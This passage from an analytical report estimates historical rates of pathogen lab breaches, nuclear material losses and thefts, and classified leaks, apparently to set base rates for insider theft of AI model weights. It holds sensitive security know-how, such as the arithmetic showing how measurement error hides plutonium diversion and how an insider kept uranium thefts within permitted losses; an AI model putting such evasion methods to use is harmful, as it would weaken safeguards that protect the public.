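The select-agent figures cover one country since 2003. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events from a worldwide search. Manheim and Lewis searched academic reviews, government documents, books and press reports, and followed up the sources they cited. They included incidents involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and excluded infections from ordinary clinical work.

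Manheim and Lewis's list includes accidents far worse than any in the American register. Anthrax from a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 100 people in 1979. Smallpox at the University of Birmingham's medical school killed one person in 1978. Manheim and Lewis also attribute the H1N1 influenza outbreak of 1977–78, which infected millions, to an accident, though they say it is unclear what type of programme was behind it.

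The list can't give a breach rate, because nobody knows how many laboratory-years it covers. Dividing 71 events by 42 years gives about 1.7 a year worldwide, but that figure mostly reflects what journalists and researchers happened to uncover. Manheim and Lewis regard the count as a lower bound, and published lists of this kind overlap very little. The entries range from mass deaths to incidents in which nobody was exposed, and the table contains some errors, such as listing smallpox as a bacterium.

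The list is more useful for finding types of failure that the American totals leave out, especially deliberate ones. Most of the deliberate events in the list up to 2005 belong to state weapons programmes. The other two are a failed anthrax attack in Tokyo in 1993 and the American anthrax letters of 2001.

### How accidents, insiders and outsiders get pathogens out

Some of the most instructive accidents began when staff wrongly believed a sample was dead. Research on level 3 and 4 pathogens is slow and awkward, so laboratories often kill a sample and send it to colleagues who can study it under lighter precautions. If the killing step fails, the laboratory unknowingly ships live pathogens with the correct paperwork. Klotz cites a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, on one such case. A Defense Department laboratory mistakenly sent live anthrax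 bacteria to almost 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years.

The staff intended to send those shipments, so no lock or guard could have stopped them. The check on whether the contents were dead kept failing for 12 years. Any recipient without permission to hold live anthrax had obtained it by accident, so this was a compromise as well as a loss of control.

The same kind of mistake led to an outbreak in Beijing in 2004, when two researchers caught SARS from incompletely inactivated samples. According to Manheim and Lewis, the researchers were working in a level 2 laboratory. They infected several other people, and one researcher's mother died. At the CDC in 2014, staff mixed up two sets of Ebola samples and sent the live ones from a level 4 laboratory to a lower-level one, though nobody caught the disease.

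In 2004–05, a single mistake sent H2N2 influenza, in a set of diagnostic test samples, to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 abroad. Nobody caught the virus. An analyst should count this as one incident, despite the more than 6,000 recipients.

The best-known insider case is the anthrax letters sent through the US mail in 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. Manheim and Lewis trace the attack to research work, which gave the sender both a supply of anthrax and the skill to grow it. A thief needs only a trace of bacteria, because it will multiply, and the number of vials in the freezer stays the same. A computer file can likewise be stolen without the original going missing.

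The FBI concluded that the sender was an Army microbiologist at Fort Detrick, a biodefence centre in Maryland, and that the spores came from a flask in his care. He died before any trial. A National Research Council panel later reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that it could not, by itself, establish where the anthrax came from. The sender's identity is therefore in doubt, but the cause of the breach is somewhat less so. The cause would still be an insider if a different worker with access to the stock sent the letters. It would be external only if an outsider obtained the anthrax without an insider's knowing help.

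The attack is not in the program's totals because it came before the reporting rules took effect in February 2003. Congress passed the law behind those rules in 2002 in response to the attack. Starting the count in 2003 leaves out the event that prompted the rules, while starting in 2001 guarantees at least one theft. Counting one theft in the 2,200 entity-years raises the upper bound from 0.14% to about 0.22% a year, and the simple estimate from zero to about 0.05%.

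The American totals include no confirmed thefts, by outsiders or anyone else. The closest documented case of an external cause is older and involved deception rather than a break-in. The Federal Select Agent Program's account of its history begins with a microbiologist's conviction for mail and wire fraud in 1995. He had misrepresented himself to a commercial supplier to buy plague bacteria. The supplier's staff did not knowingly help him, so the cause counts as external.

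The 14 security matters that the program passed to the FBI in 2024 included a trespasser who never reached the registered area, a suspected phishing email, and a former employee whom the program linked to a loss. Having only two outside approaches in a year, across 230 entities, suggests that the lack of thefts may be partly due to a lack of attempts, though entities may not notice or report every attempt.

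| Cause | Lapse | Loss of control | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Record-keeping errors behind eight of the nine losses in 2024 | Nearly all of the 83 releases from registered entities in 2024, presumably; SARS in Beijing, 2004 | Live anthrax sent to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years, where recipients had no permission to hold it |
| Insider | No separate count | No separate count; a deliberate release would look like an accident in the totals | Anthrax letters, 2001 (probable; the FBI's attribution is in doubt) |
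| External | Trespasser at a registered entity, 2024 | No documented case in the American totals | Plague bacteria bought by fraud, 1995; no confirmed theft in 2003–2015 or 2017–2024 |

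## Counting missing and stolen nuclear material

Plutonium and enriched uranium can't replicate as anthrax can, so a plant can look for thefts by measuring its stock and comparing the result with its records. But large plants can't measure accurately enough to notice that a bomb's worth of material is missing, and some have reported much larger shortfalls with no other sign of theft. Knowledge of actual nuclear thefts comes mainly from arrests and seizures.

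### How a plant balances its books

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% the isotope uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, treats 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU as enough for a bomb.

Where the material comes in sealed items, such as warheads or finished fuel rods, staff can simply count them. At a plant that dissolves, mixes or presses it, they have to weigh and sample it instead. They usually draw up a full balance once a year:

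1. Measure the opening stock.
2. Add whatever the plant received or produced.
3. Subtract whatever it shipped out, including waste.
4. Stop work, clean out the equipment and measure the closing stock.

The first three steps give the amount that should be there. The gap between that and the measured closing stock is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

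Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If staff find only 570 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg. A negative MUF means staff found more than expected.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero, even where everyone is honest. Repeated measurements of the same batch give slightly different results. Powder sticks to ducts and to the inside of gloveboxes (the sealed cabinets in which staff handle the material), where instruments measure it badly. Staff can only estimate how much leaves in rags, filters and sludge, and if they always estimate too low, the shortfall grows year after year instead of averaging out.

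These errors can be very large. *Highly Enriched Uranium*, a US government history of the country's stock, reports that by 1996 the Savannah River plant in South Carolina had 422 kg more uranium-235 than its records listed. The surplus presumably came from such errors rather than from uranium secretly brought into the plant.

A shortfall doesn't prove theft, and material can be stolen without causing one. A theft of 10 kg doesn't show up in the balance if staff also overestimate the closing stock by 10 kg. A thief who helps keep the books can also record the stolen material as waste.

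### What a 1% error can hide

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%, its material unaccounted for (MUF) will typically vary by chance by about 80 kg (one standard deviation). A shortfall or surplus of tens of kilograms is therefore normal in a year without theft.

The plant wants an alarm that seldom sounds without cause. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has to set the threshold at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. It also wants a 95% chance of catching a real theft. For that, the stolen amount must exceed the threshold by another 1.65 standard deviations, because a measurement error in the thief's favour could otherwise pull the result back below it. The smallest theft that the plant can reliably detect is

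(1.65 + 1.65) × 80 = 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg

A theft of 264 kg would be 33 times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A theft of exactly 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Moving the alarm threshold up to 264 kg would almost eliminate false alarms, but the plant would then miss half of all thefts of that size.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990 about Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was to recover plutonium from used reactor fuel. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) gives Miller's result as 246 kg, which implies a slightly smaller throughput of about 7,500 kg. Lyman adds that in 2001 the IAEA still expected 1% uncertainty at such plants.

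By the same arithmetic, a reported MUF is weak evidence of theft. At the plant in the example, a MUF of 30 kg is almost as likely without a theft of 8 kg as with one, so it should raise the estimated odds of such a theft by only about 3%.

Defenders of the system reply that plants don't rely on the balance alone. Cameras record who opens a vessel, seals on containers reveal tampering, and detectors at the doors can pick up radiation. These safeguards don't depend on weighing plutonium to within 1%. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the US government's plutonium history, explains that investigators check a shortfall against other security events, and that theft is a less likely explanation if they find no breach.

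This reply is good when the thief is an outsider, who has to get through all of those barriers. It is weaker when the thief is an insider whose job includes opening the vessels, and weaker still when the plant's own operator or government wants the material. The team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho said the most important factor in their success was the full cooperation of the operator, the state and the IAEA.

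Drawing up the balance more often also helps. If the plant in the example did so every week, about 154 kg would pass through between balances, the standard deviation would fall to about 1.5 kg, and the smallest detectable theft would be about 5 kg. Miller agreed that weekly balances could reveal a sudden theft of 8 kg. But a full inventory takes about a week, so doing one every week would leave no time for processing. The plant would instead have to estimate the material inside its machinery while it was running, which adds error.

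Weekly balances are also less useful against a thief who takes material slowly. Someone who takes 8 kg evenly over a year removes about 154 g a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation. Adding up the 52 results helps if their errors are independent, but the smallest theft the plant could reliably detect over the year would still be about 37 kg. If the errors all come from one badly calibrated instrument, they add up instead of cancelling, and the figure returns to 264 kg. With a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly balances would also produce two or three false alarms a year, and someone would have to investigate each one.

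Lyman's best evidence that nuclear accounting works less well in practice than in theory is a leak at Thorp, a plant at Sellafield in north-west England that recovered plutonium from used fuel. In 2001 the operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), and European inspectors described the plant's "near real time" accounting as fully operational. A pipe later began to leak, and the loss went unnoticed for eight months. About 190 kg of plutonium in solution had escaped before anyone confirmed the leak in 2005. The accounting staff noticed the loss before any safety alarm detected it, so the system worked, but far too slowly to stop a thief.

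### Tonnes missing on paper

The United States has published the longest record. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012), the government produced or acquired 111.7 tonnes of plutonium over those 65 years. Nuclear tests, waste, radioactive decay and transfers removed 14.0 tonnes. After a small adjustment for secret transactions and rounding, 97.8 tonnes should have remained, but the inventory came to 95.4 tonnes. The 2.4-tonne difference would be enough for 300 bombs.

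The shortfall was 2.8 tonnes in 1994, and it fell because workers recovered 0.4 tonnes while cleaning out and closing old facilities at Rocky Flats in Colorado and Hanford in Washington state. The department attributes most of the shortfall to waste. It says that 0.8 of the 0.9 tonnes still missing at Rocky Flats went to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s, in waste shipments that contained more plutonium than the records showed. About two-thirds of the 1994 shortfall dates from before the late 1960s, when measurements were cruder.

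The recovered plutonium is good evidence that much of the shortfall was never stolen, but it can't rule out that some was, since 8 kg is only 0.3% of 2.4 tonnes.

For HEU, the cumulative net shortfall to September 1996 was 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, about half at government sites and half at private companies. The surplus at Savannah River offsets part of the shortfall elsewhere, which includes 1,017 kg at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. The figure also excludes uranium in the enrichment machinery, because nobody could separate the highly enriched part of that stock from the rest.

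Lyman collected comparable figures from Japan and Britain. The last column of the table uses the IAEA's thresholds.

| Stock or plant | Period | Shortfall | Bombs' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government plutonium | 1944–2009 | 2.4 tonnes | 300 |
| US HEU | 1945–1996 | 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 | About 130 |
| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 1977–2003 | 206 kg of plutonium, later revised to 59 kg | 26, later 7 |
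| Tokai fuel plant, Japan | 1988–1994 | About 69 kg of plutonium, later under 10 kg | 9, later about 1 |
| Sellafield, UK | Audit published in 2005 | 29.6 kg of plutonium | 4 |

The first Tokai figure compares the plutonium estimated to be in the used fuel with what the plant measured on arrival, so it is not strictly a MUF. A few months after admitting to the 206 kg gap, Japan explained 147 kg of it, saying that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal fuel casings and 29 kg had decayed. Lyman doubts that anyone could know those amounts so exactly, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

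At the Tokai fuel plant, most of the missing plutonium was probably dust inside the gloveboxes. The instrument that measured the dust in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg on a total of 69 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator refused at first, but after a campaign group publicised the dispute in 1994, it spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. By late 1996 the shortfall was below 10 kg.

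BNFL denied that anyone had removed material from Sellafield. In a statement quoted by edie, an environmental news site, the company compared its MUF to the errors in extracting gold from ore, and pointed out that some years show gains and others losses. Measurement error should produce both. A long run of losses would be more worrying, although underestimating waste would cause one just as slow theft would.

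### The missing uranium at Apollo

The strongest suspicion of theft concerns a shortfall at Apollo, Pennsylvania, where the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel from government-owned HEU. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* reports that, after a 1965 inventory revealed a large shortage, the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, concluded in 1966 that 178 kg of uranium-235 was missing. Known processing losses explained all but 93.8 kg. After the plant closed, the total was more than 330 kg.

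The size of the loss proves little by itself. The government's table of commercial sites lists NUMEC first, with 345 kg, but Nuclear Fuel Services is close behind with 325 kg. By the end of 1966, NUMEC had lost about 1.2% of the uranium-235 it had received. On one nuclear rocket contract, it lost 6%.

In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) argue that it did. Both are former officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the regulator's work in 1975. They contend that NUMEC lost a larger share of its HEU than comparable firms, had lax security, and regularly sent nuclear shipments to Israel that the regulator didn't check. Its owners and executives had close ties to Israeli officials, and four Israelis linked to intelligence visited the plant in 1968. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that he had seen armed strangers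 loading what looked like HEU canisters onto a truck in 1965.

The most important evidence is the traces of uranium enriched to 97.7% that the CIA reportedly found in samples it took near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona in 1968. The United States made uranium of that grade only at Portsmouth, Ohio, for naval reactor fuel, which NUMEC processed. If the report is accurate, these traces are much stronger evidence than any figure for material unaccounted for (MUF). But two other companies in the government's table also had naval fuel divisions, so the enrichment level alone would not identify NUMEC's Apollo plant as the source.

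NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, maintained that processing losses explained the shortage, and prosecutors never charged him. Congress's auditors found no definitive answer in 1978, reporting that FBI agents had circumstantial information but "no substantive proof of a diversion" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2010). *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017) suggests that the uranium might be in a nearby waste dump. A White House official who heard the CIA's case in 1977 called it "persuasive, though not conclusive", and the agency still keeps much of it secret.

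An analyst should record a loss of control at the Apollo plant and calculate the theft rate twice, once counting the case as a theft and once not. The government's tables name 32 sites that handled highly enriched uranium. If we guess that each did so for an average of 20 years, the record covers 640 facility-years. With one theft, the estimated rate is about 0.16% a year, with an upper 95% bound of about 0.7%. With none, the upper bound is about 0.5%, so the disputed case changes the bound fairly little.

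A bigger problem with both bounds is that the rule of three assumes somebody would have noticed a theft. Sites with shortfalls of hundreds of kilograms could easily have missed one, so the bounds apply only to thefts that leave some trace other than a shortfall.

### What the IAEA database counts

The IAEA also keeps a worldwide register of nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control, which listed 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 359 of them were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 3,147 probably were not, and states had supplied too little information to classify the other 1,120. The 359 are not all real nuclear crimes, because the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* includes scams in that group, such as offers to sell harmless material as uranium.

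Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that 730 of the incidents were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55%, or about 400, happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70%. In more than 59% of the transport cases, or roughly 240, the material is still missing.

The 730 and the 359 overlap, so adding them would count some cases twice. Most thefts fall outside the malicious group. States reported 20 thefts for 2024, according to a summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The IAEA classed 11 as having an unclear motive and seven as unconnected with trafficking or malicious use. All 20 involved radioactive sources, the sealed capsules found in industrial gauges and medical machines, and 18 posed little danger to health. Thieves may want such devices for their resale or scrap value.

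A radioactive source of this kind cannot be made into a nuclear bomb, so these thefts are weak evidence of how well countries guard plutonium and HEU. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that about 650 incidents, or 14% of the total, involved nuclear material of any kind. That count includes natural and low-enriched uranium, which are not directly usable in a bomb. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

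Published counts of cases involving weapons-usable material differ. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* lists 17 confirmed trafficking cases with HEU or plutonium by the end of 2001. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* lists 14 malicious or trafficking cases since 1993, 12 with enriched uranium and two with plutonium. A cumulative count can't fall over time, so the two must use different definitions. The number of seizures may also differ from the number of thefts, since one theft may lead to several seizures and another to none.

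Reporting is voluntary and uneven. Of the 145 participating states, 34 reported incidents in 2025, and the register doesn't show whether the other 111 had no incidents or didn't report them. Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, which the IAEA attributes to late reports of older incidents. A jump in 2006 and 2007 came from a change in how one country reported incidents.

The register's greatest weakness as a source of base rates is that it has no denominator, though a partial one exists for transport. The IAEA estimates that carriers make 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material a year. At that rate, they would have made 660 million shipments over the 33 years. There were about 400 reported thefts or attempts, or one per 1.6 million shipments. But most of those shipments probably carried medical and industrial material, so the figure can't be applied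 to a convoy carrying plutonium.

To estimate how often thieves take weapons-usable material, an analyst would need the number of sites that held it each year, the number of people with access and the number of shipments. The register includes none of these, so 14 cases in 27 years could reflect excellent security at thousands of sites or poor security at a few dozen.

### Insiders, intruders and mistakes

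The cases don't give a rate, but insiders committed or assisted every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known, according to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). In the other cases, someone took bulk material without anyone noticing it was gone, and Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were probably responsible for those too.

The clearest example is Leonid Smirnov, an engineer who had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* says he weighed highly enriched uranium (HEU), accounted for it and handed it out to research teams. In 1992, as inflation reduced the value of his pay, he decided to steal enough HEU to buy a new stove and refrigerator.

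In *Yuri Smirnov*, an American television interview by PBS's Frontline (which gives his first name as both Yuri and Leonid), Smirnov describes how he stole nuclear material from his laboratory. He pocketed 50 to 70 g at a time while his colleagues took smoking breaks. The laboratory's rules allowed for a certain "irretrievable loss" in processing, and he kept his thefts within it. The doors had no radiation detectors. Between May and September he took about 1.5 kg, which he kept in a jar on his balcony.

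Smirnov's thefts never showed up in the accounts. Police arrested him in October 1992 on suspicion of stealing equipment, and only then discovered the uranium. He had no buyer. At 50 to 70 g a time, he must have made 21 to 30 trips, but the thefts count as one incident. The same year, workers at a plant in Glazov, also in Russia, stole low-enriched uranium the same way, by keeping the amounts they took within the permitted losses.

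The claim that insiders are always involved rests on few cases. Between 1992 and 1994, authorities recovered weapons-usable material in at least seven clear cases that appeared to lead back to the former Soviet Union. Even if insiders were involved in seven out of seven thefts, the true share of thefts involving an insider could still be as low as 65%, because a share that low would produce seven in a row about one time in 20. Several of these cases also date from the same economic collapse, so they are not fully independent.

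Cases missing from the record probably strengthen the finding, because guards are likely to notice an armed robbery but a quiet theft by an employee may never be discovered. Bunn and Sagan therefore have good reason to treat insiders as the main danger for bulk material.

Outsiders have broken into sites that hold highly enriched uranium (HEU), but no known intruder has left with any. In November 2007, armed men got through the electrified fence at Pelindaba, a South African research centre that stored HEU from the country's former weapons programme. They reached a control room and shot an employee, while a second group attacked another part of the site. All the attackers escaped without taking nuclear material. The breach was external, unless a staff member knowingly helped them.

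In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12. They reached the outer wall of the building that stores much of America's HEU, painted slogans on it and waited for the guards. This intrusion and the one at Pelindaba were both security lapses, but neither shows how often a determined thief would succeed, because the activists never tried to enter the building and nobody has established what the men at Pelindaba wanted. Staged attacks on nuclear plants test the guards better because the intruders try to reach the material.

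Crews have also moved nuclear weapons by mistake. On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing that the missiles carried no nuclear warheads. The bomber stayed parked overnight and flew the next day to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where staff eventually noticed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that the warheads had left storage, and they went without the security that nuclear weapons require.

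No unauthorised person obtained the warheads, so this was an accidental loss of control and not a compromise. The leak at Thorp belongs in the same category, but staff there had to find a gradual loss in a stream of solution that they could measure only roughly. The crews at Minot needed only to look at six missiles. They missed the warheads because several people in turn skipped the checks that would have revealed them, not because of weighing errors.

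## Counting leaks and thefts of classified information

A government can't detect thefts of information by checking an inventory, as a nuclear plant does for its material, because copying a file leaves the original in place. It learns of them mostly by catching spies or seeing classified information in the press. The United States publishes figures on both, and on how many people hold security clearances, so an analyst can calculate rough rates per person.

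### Clearances, compartments and the number of people

The US government classifies information at three levels, by the harm its disclosure could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A clearance is an official decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a given level.

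To open a classified file, a person needs both a clearance at that level and a need-to-know, which means that their job requires the information. The most sensitive intelligence is divided into compartments, each with its own list of approved people, and an analyst with a Top Secret clearance may have access to almost none of them. If these rules work, one person can take only a small share of the whole, but several of the largest leaks came from computer systems that did not enforce them.

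The last detailed count of people with US security clearances is for 1 October 2019. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from ODNI, which oversees US intelligence agencies, gives a total of 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information. Of these, 2,949,756 had access, about 1.25 million of them at Top Secret. The other eligible people held clearances in case they needed access at short notice. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) describes 2019 as the last year for which ODNI released such a report.

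GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives a newer official figure, but for a broader group. It puts the "national security population" at about 5.4 million on 1 October 2022, including people eligible for sensitive posts as well as those eligible to see classified information. GAO also checked 305 of the statistics that agencies supply about clearances and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. Any rate per cleared person is therefore reliable to one significant figure at best.

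### Americans who spied

The best list of American spies comes from PERSEREC, a US defence research centre. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 people on it. The list includes Americans convicted of espionage or attempted espionage, and those who died, defected or made a plea bargain before such a conviction, if there was clear evidence against them. It also includes people charged as unregistered foreign agents, if they had collected information and meant to pass it on. The details come from public sources.

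| Began spying | People | Held a clearance at the time | Passed information | Volunteered | Money as the only or main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 62 | 34 of 67 | 30 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 45 | 47 of 74 | 47 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 48 | 39 of 66 | 25 |

Of the 207 people known to have either volunteered or been recruited, 120 (58%) volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. A security office that concentrates on spotting foreign recruiters would therefore miss most of these cases at the start.

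Money was the only or main motive for about half of the 209 people. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, came second at a quarter, and were almost as common as money among people who began spying after 1990. Disgruntlement with an employer accounted for 13%. Coercion, such as blackmail, was the main motive for five people, all of whom began before 1980. Herbig warns that these judgments are subjective, since spies tend to describe their motives favorably after their arrest.

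Authorities intercepted 54 of the 209 people on the list before they had passed on any information, often through a sting. One retired Navy submariner left thumb drives in a hollow tree for the FBI, which was posing as a Russian contact. His case counts toward the number of people willing to spy, but Russia received nothing from him.

The rate should count only people who held clearances, because the denominator excludes everyone else. Of the 62 people who had no clearance when they began spying, 21 relied on an accomplice with access, 16 passed unclassified information and ten used what they remembered from earlier jobs. That leaves 37 people with clearances who began spying in the 26 years from 1990 to 2015.

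The number of cleared people varied a good deal over those years. Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* gives 3.2 million for 1993, an estimate of 2.4 million for 2009, and 4.9 million for 2012. Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* reports a peak of 5.1 million in 2013 and 4.2 million in 2015. If the average was 3.5 million, the exposure is 91 million person-years:

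37 / 91 million = 0.4 new spies per million person-years

If an average of 2.5 million Americans held clearances, the rate would rise from 0.4 to nearly 0.6 known spies per million cleared people per year. With an average of 4.5 million, it would fall to 0.3. At a rate of 0.4, an organisation where 500 people have access for five years would have a 0.1% chance of at least one spy. In Nevo's example, each of 50 employees has a 2% chance of leaking the weights. Even if that 2% covers ten years, it is about 5,000 times the rate at which cleared Americans became known spies.

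The rate is low partly because many cleared people are soldiers or technicians who see little that a foreign government would pay for. Of the 37 cleared spies since 1990, 26 held Top Secret clearances, although only a third of cleared people did in 2019. If that share was typical, the rate was about 0.9 per million for Top Secret holders and 0.2 for other cleared people. Either better access makes spying more tempting, or investigators watch Top Secret holders more closely. A small group with access to one very valuable thing might have an even higher rate, but PERSEREC's figures can't show how much higher.

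The count for the latest years will probably rise. PERSEREC added 36 people between its 2008 and 2017 reports, and some of them had begun spying decades earlier.

### Leaks that reach the Justice Department

Counts of leaks to the press are much larger. When an intelligence agency believes that someone has illegally disclosed classified information, it sends the Justice Department a "crimes report", or referral. The Federation of American Scientists obtained the annual totals for 2009 to 2015, which ranged from 18 to 55. Referrals averaged 39 a year from 2009 to 2016, then numbered 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). POGO, an American watchdog group, reports 71 for 2019 and 55 for the first three quarters of 2020 in *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump*.

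With about 4.5 million cleared people, 39 referrals a year is roughly nine per million person-years. The 2019 figures give 17 per million. These rates are about 20 and 40 times the rate for spies.

The most important difference is that PERSEREC counts named people, while a referral usually concerns a leak by someone unknown. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies made 183 referrals between 2005 and 2009, from which the FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, or 2.8 a year. PERSEREC's list has 2.6 people a year from 1990 to 2015, whether or not they held a security clearance. Counting only identified leakers therefore removes most of the gap.

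Leaks to the press are also easy to detect, because an agency can recognise its own secret in a published article and file a report that day. A foreign intelligence service that buys the same secret will keep quiet about it.

Many referrals lead nowhere because prosecution can harm the agency. Before opening an investigation, the Justice Department asks the agency 11 questions, including whether the published material is accurate and whether it could be declassified for a trial. Answering them may confirm the leak, and a trial may reveal more classified information. Janet Reno, then attorney general, said in 2000 that the department received about 50 reports of media leaks a year, and that agencies asked for investigations of only 20 to 25.

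The number of referrals also depends on how keen agency leaders are to pursue leakers. The CIA made 75 referrals in 2017, most of them about leaks from earlier years. Only 41% came in the same year that the agency opened a file on the leak, compared with 93% over the previous decade. David Laufman, who supervised leak investigations at the Justice Department until early 2018, told POGO that more of the referrals were weak. The jump from 39 to 120 referrals is therefore poor evidence that leaking tripled.

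Referrals can also overstate the number of leakers. The National Security Agency (NSA) made two referrals on the day the *Guardian* published its first story from Edward Snowden's documents. The average of about 40 a year is probably the better guide, since it is close to what Reno described for the late 1990s, but it still excludes leaks that an agency chose not to report.

### Grimes's model of how long a secret lasts

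*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (David Robert Grimes, 2016) takes a different approach, modelling how the chance of exposure grows with the number of people who know a secret. Grimes built the model to test whether, for example, NASA could have faked the Moon landings without anyone talking.

Suppose each person has a small chance p of exposing the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If N people know it and act independently, the arithmetic is the same as for Nevo's 50 employees, and the chance of at least one leak in the year is

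φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats φ as the expected number of leaks per year and applies the usual formula for rare events over t years:

chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−tφ)

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that had come out and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. Setting the formula equal to 50% and solving gives a lower bound on p for each case.

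| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | p, per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an NSA programme for collecting internet data | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest value, 4.1 per million, to favour the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, or about 1,250 people for ten years. NASA's 411,000 staff would have had a 95% chance of exposing a faked Moon landing within four years.

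Grimes's equations use φ, a probability, as the yearly rate of leaks, so the rate can't exceed one even when a very large group would be expected to leak more than once a year. Using the expected number of leaks, N × p, instead would cut the time to a 95% chance of a leak about the Moon landings from 3.7 years to 1.8. For a group of 500, the two rates are almost identical, so this flaw matters little for a single company.

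The original paper also used the wrong formula for groups whose size changes. It showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling as conspirators died, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) accumulates the yearly rates over time, so the chance only goes up. The later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected version. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the input values "completely unsupportable", whether or not the equations were correct.

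The more serious complaint, which Ross makes in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, is that Grimes counts everyone who works for an organisation as a conspirator. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the entire staff of the NSA, and Grimes accepts that far fewer would have known. If only 1,000 knew, p would be 123 per million, 30 times as high.

The choice of cases pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this choice to judging toupees by the ones you notice. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that nobody can say what share of secrets come out, because the ones that are still secret can't be listed.

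This bias could be large. If 100 secret programmes were each known to 1,000 people for six years and one leaked, the true rate would be one leak in 600,000 person-years, or 1.7 per million. An analyst who used Grimes's method and knew only about the programme that leaked would get 123 per million. Grimes acknowledges the bias but expects the generous headcounts to outweigh it, which cannot be checked without a list of kept secrets.

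The model also counts a secret as lost only when it becomes public. If an employee quietly sold a document to a foreign service, the document would be compromised, but the model would still count the secret as safe. The insiders in all three of Grimes's cases exposed something they thought was wrong, so their motive was different from that of someone who sells secrets.

The next table applies each rate to 500 people over five years.

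| Source of the rate | Events per million person-years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Known spies with any clearance, 1990–2015 | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| Known spies with Top Secret clearance, 1990–2015 | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| Grimes's lowest estimate | 4.1 | 1% |
| Leak referrals, 2009–2016 | 9 | 2% |
| Leak referrals, 2019 | 17 | 4% |
| Grimes's highest estimate | 245 | 44% |

The first five rows differ by a factor of about 40, mostly because some count only cases in which the leaker was identified. The last row is based on one scandal at one laboratory. For insider theft, 0.1% to 4% seems a reasonable starting range, before correcting for undetected spies or for the value of what the 500 people can access.

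### How insiders took the material, and how much

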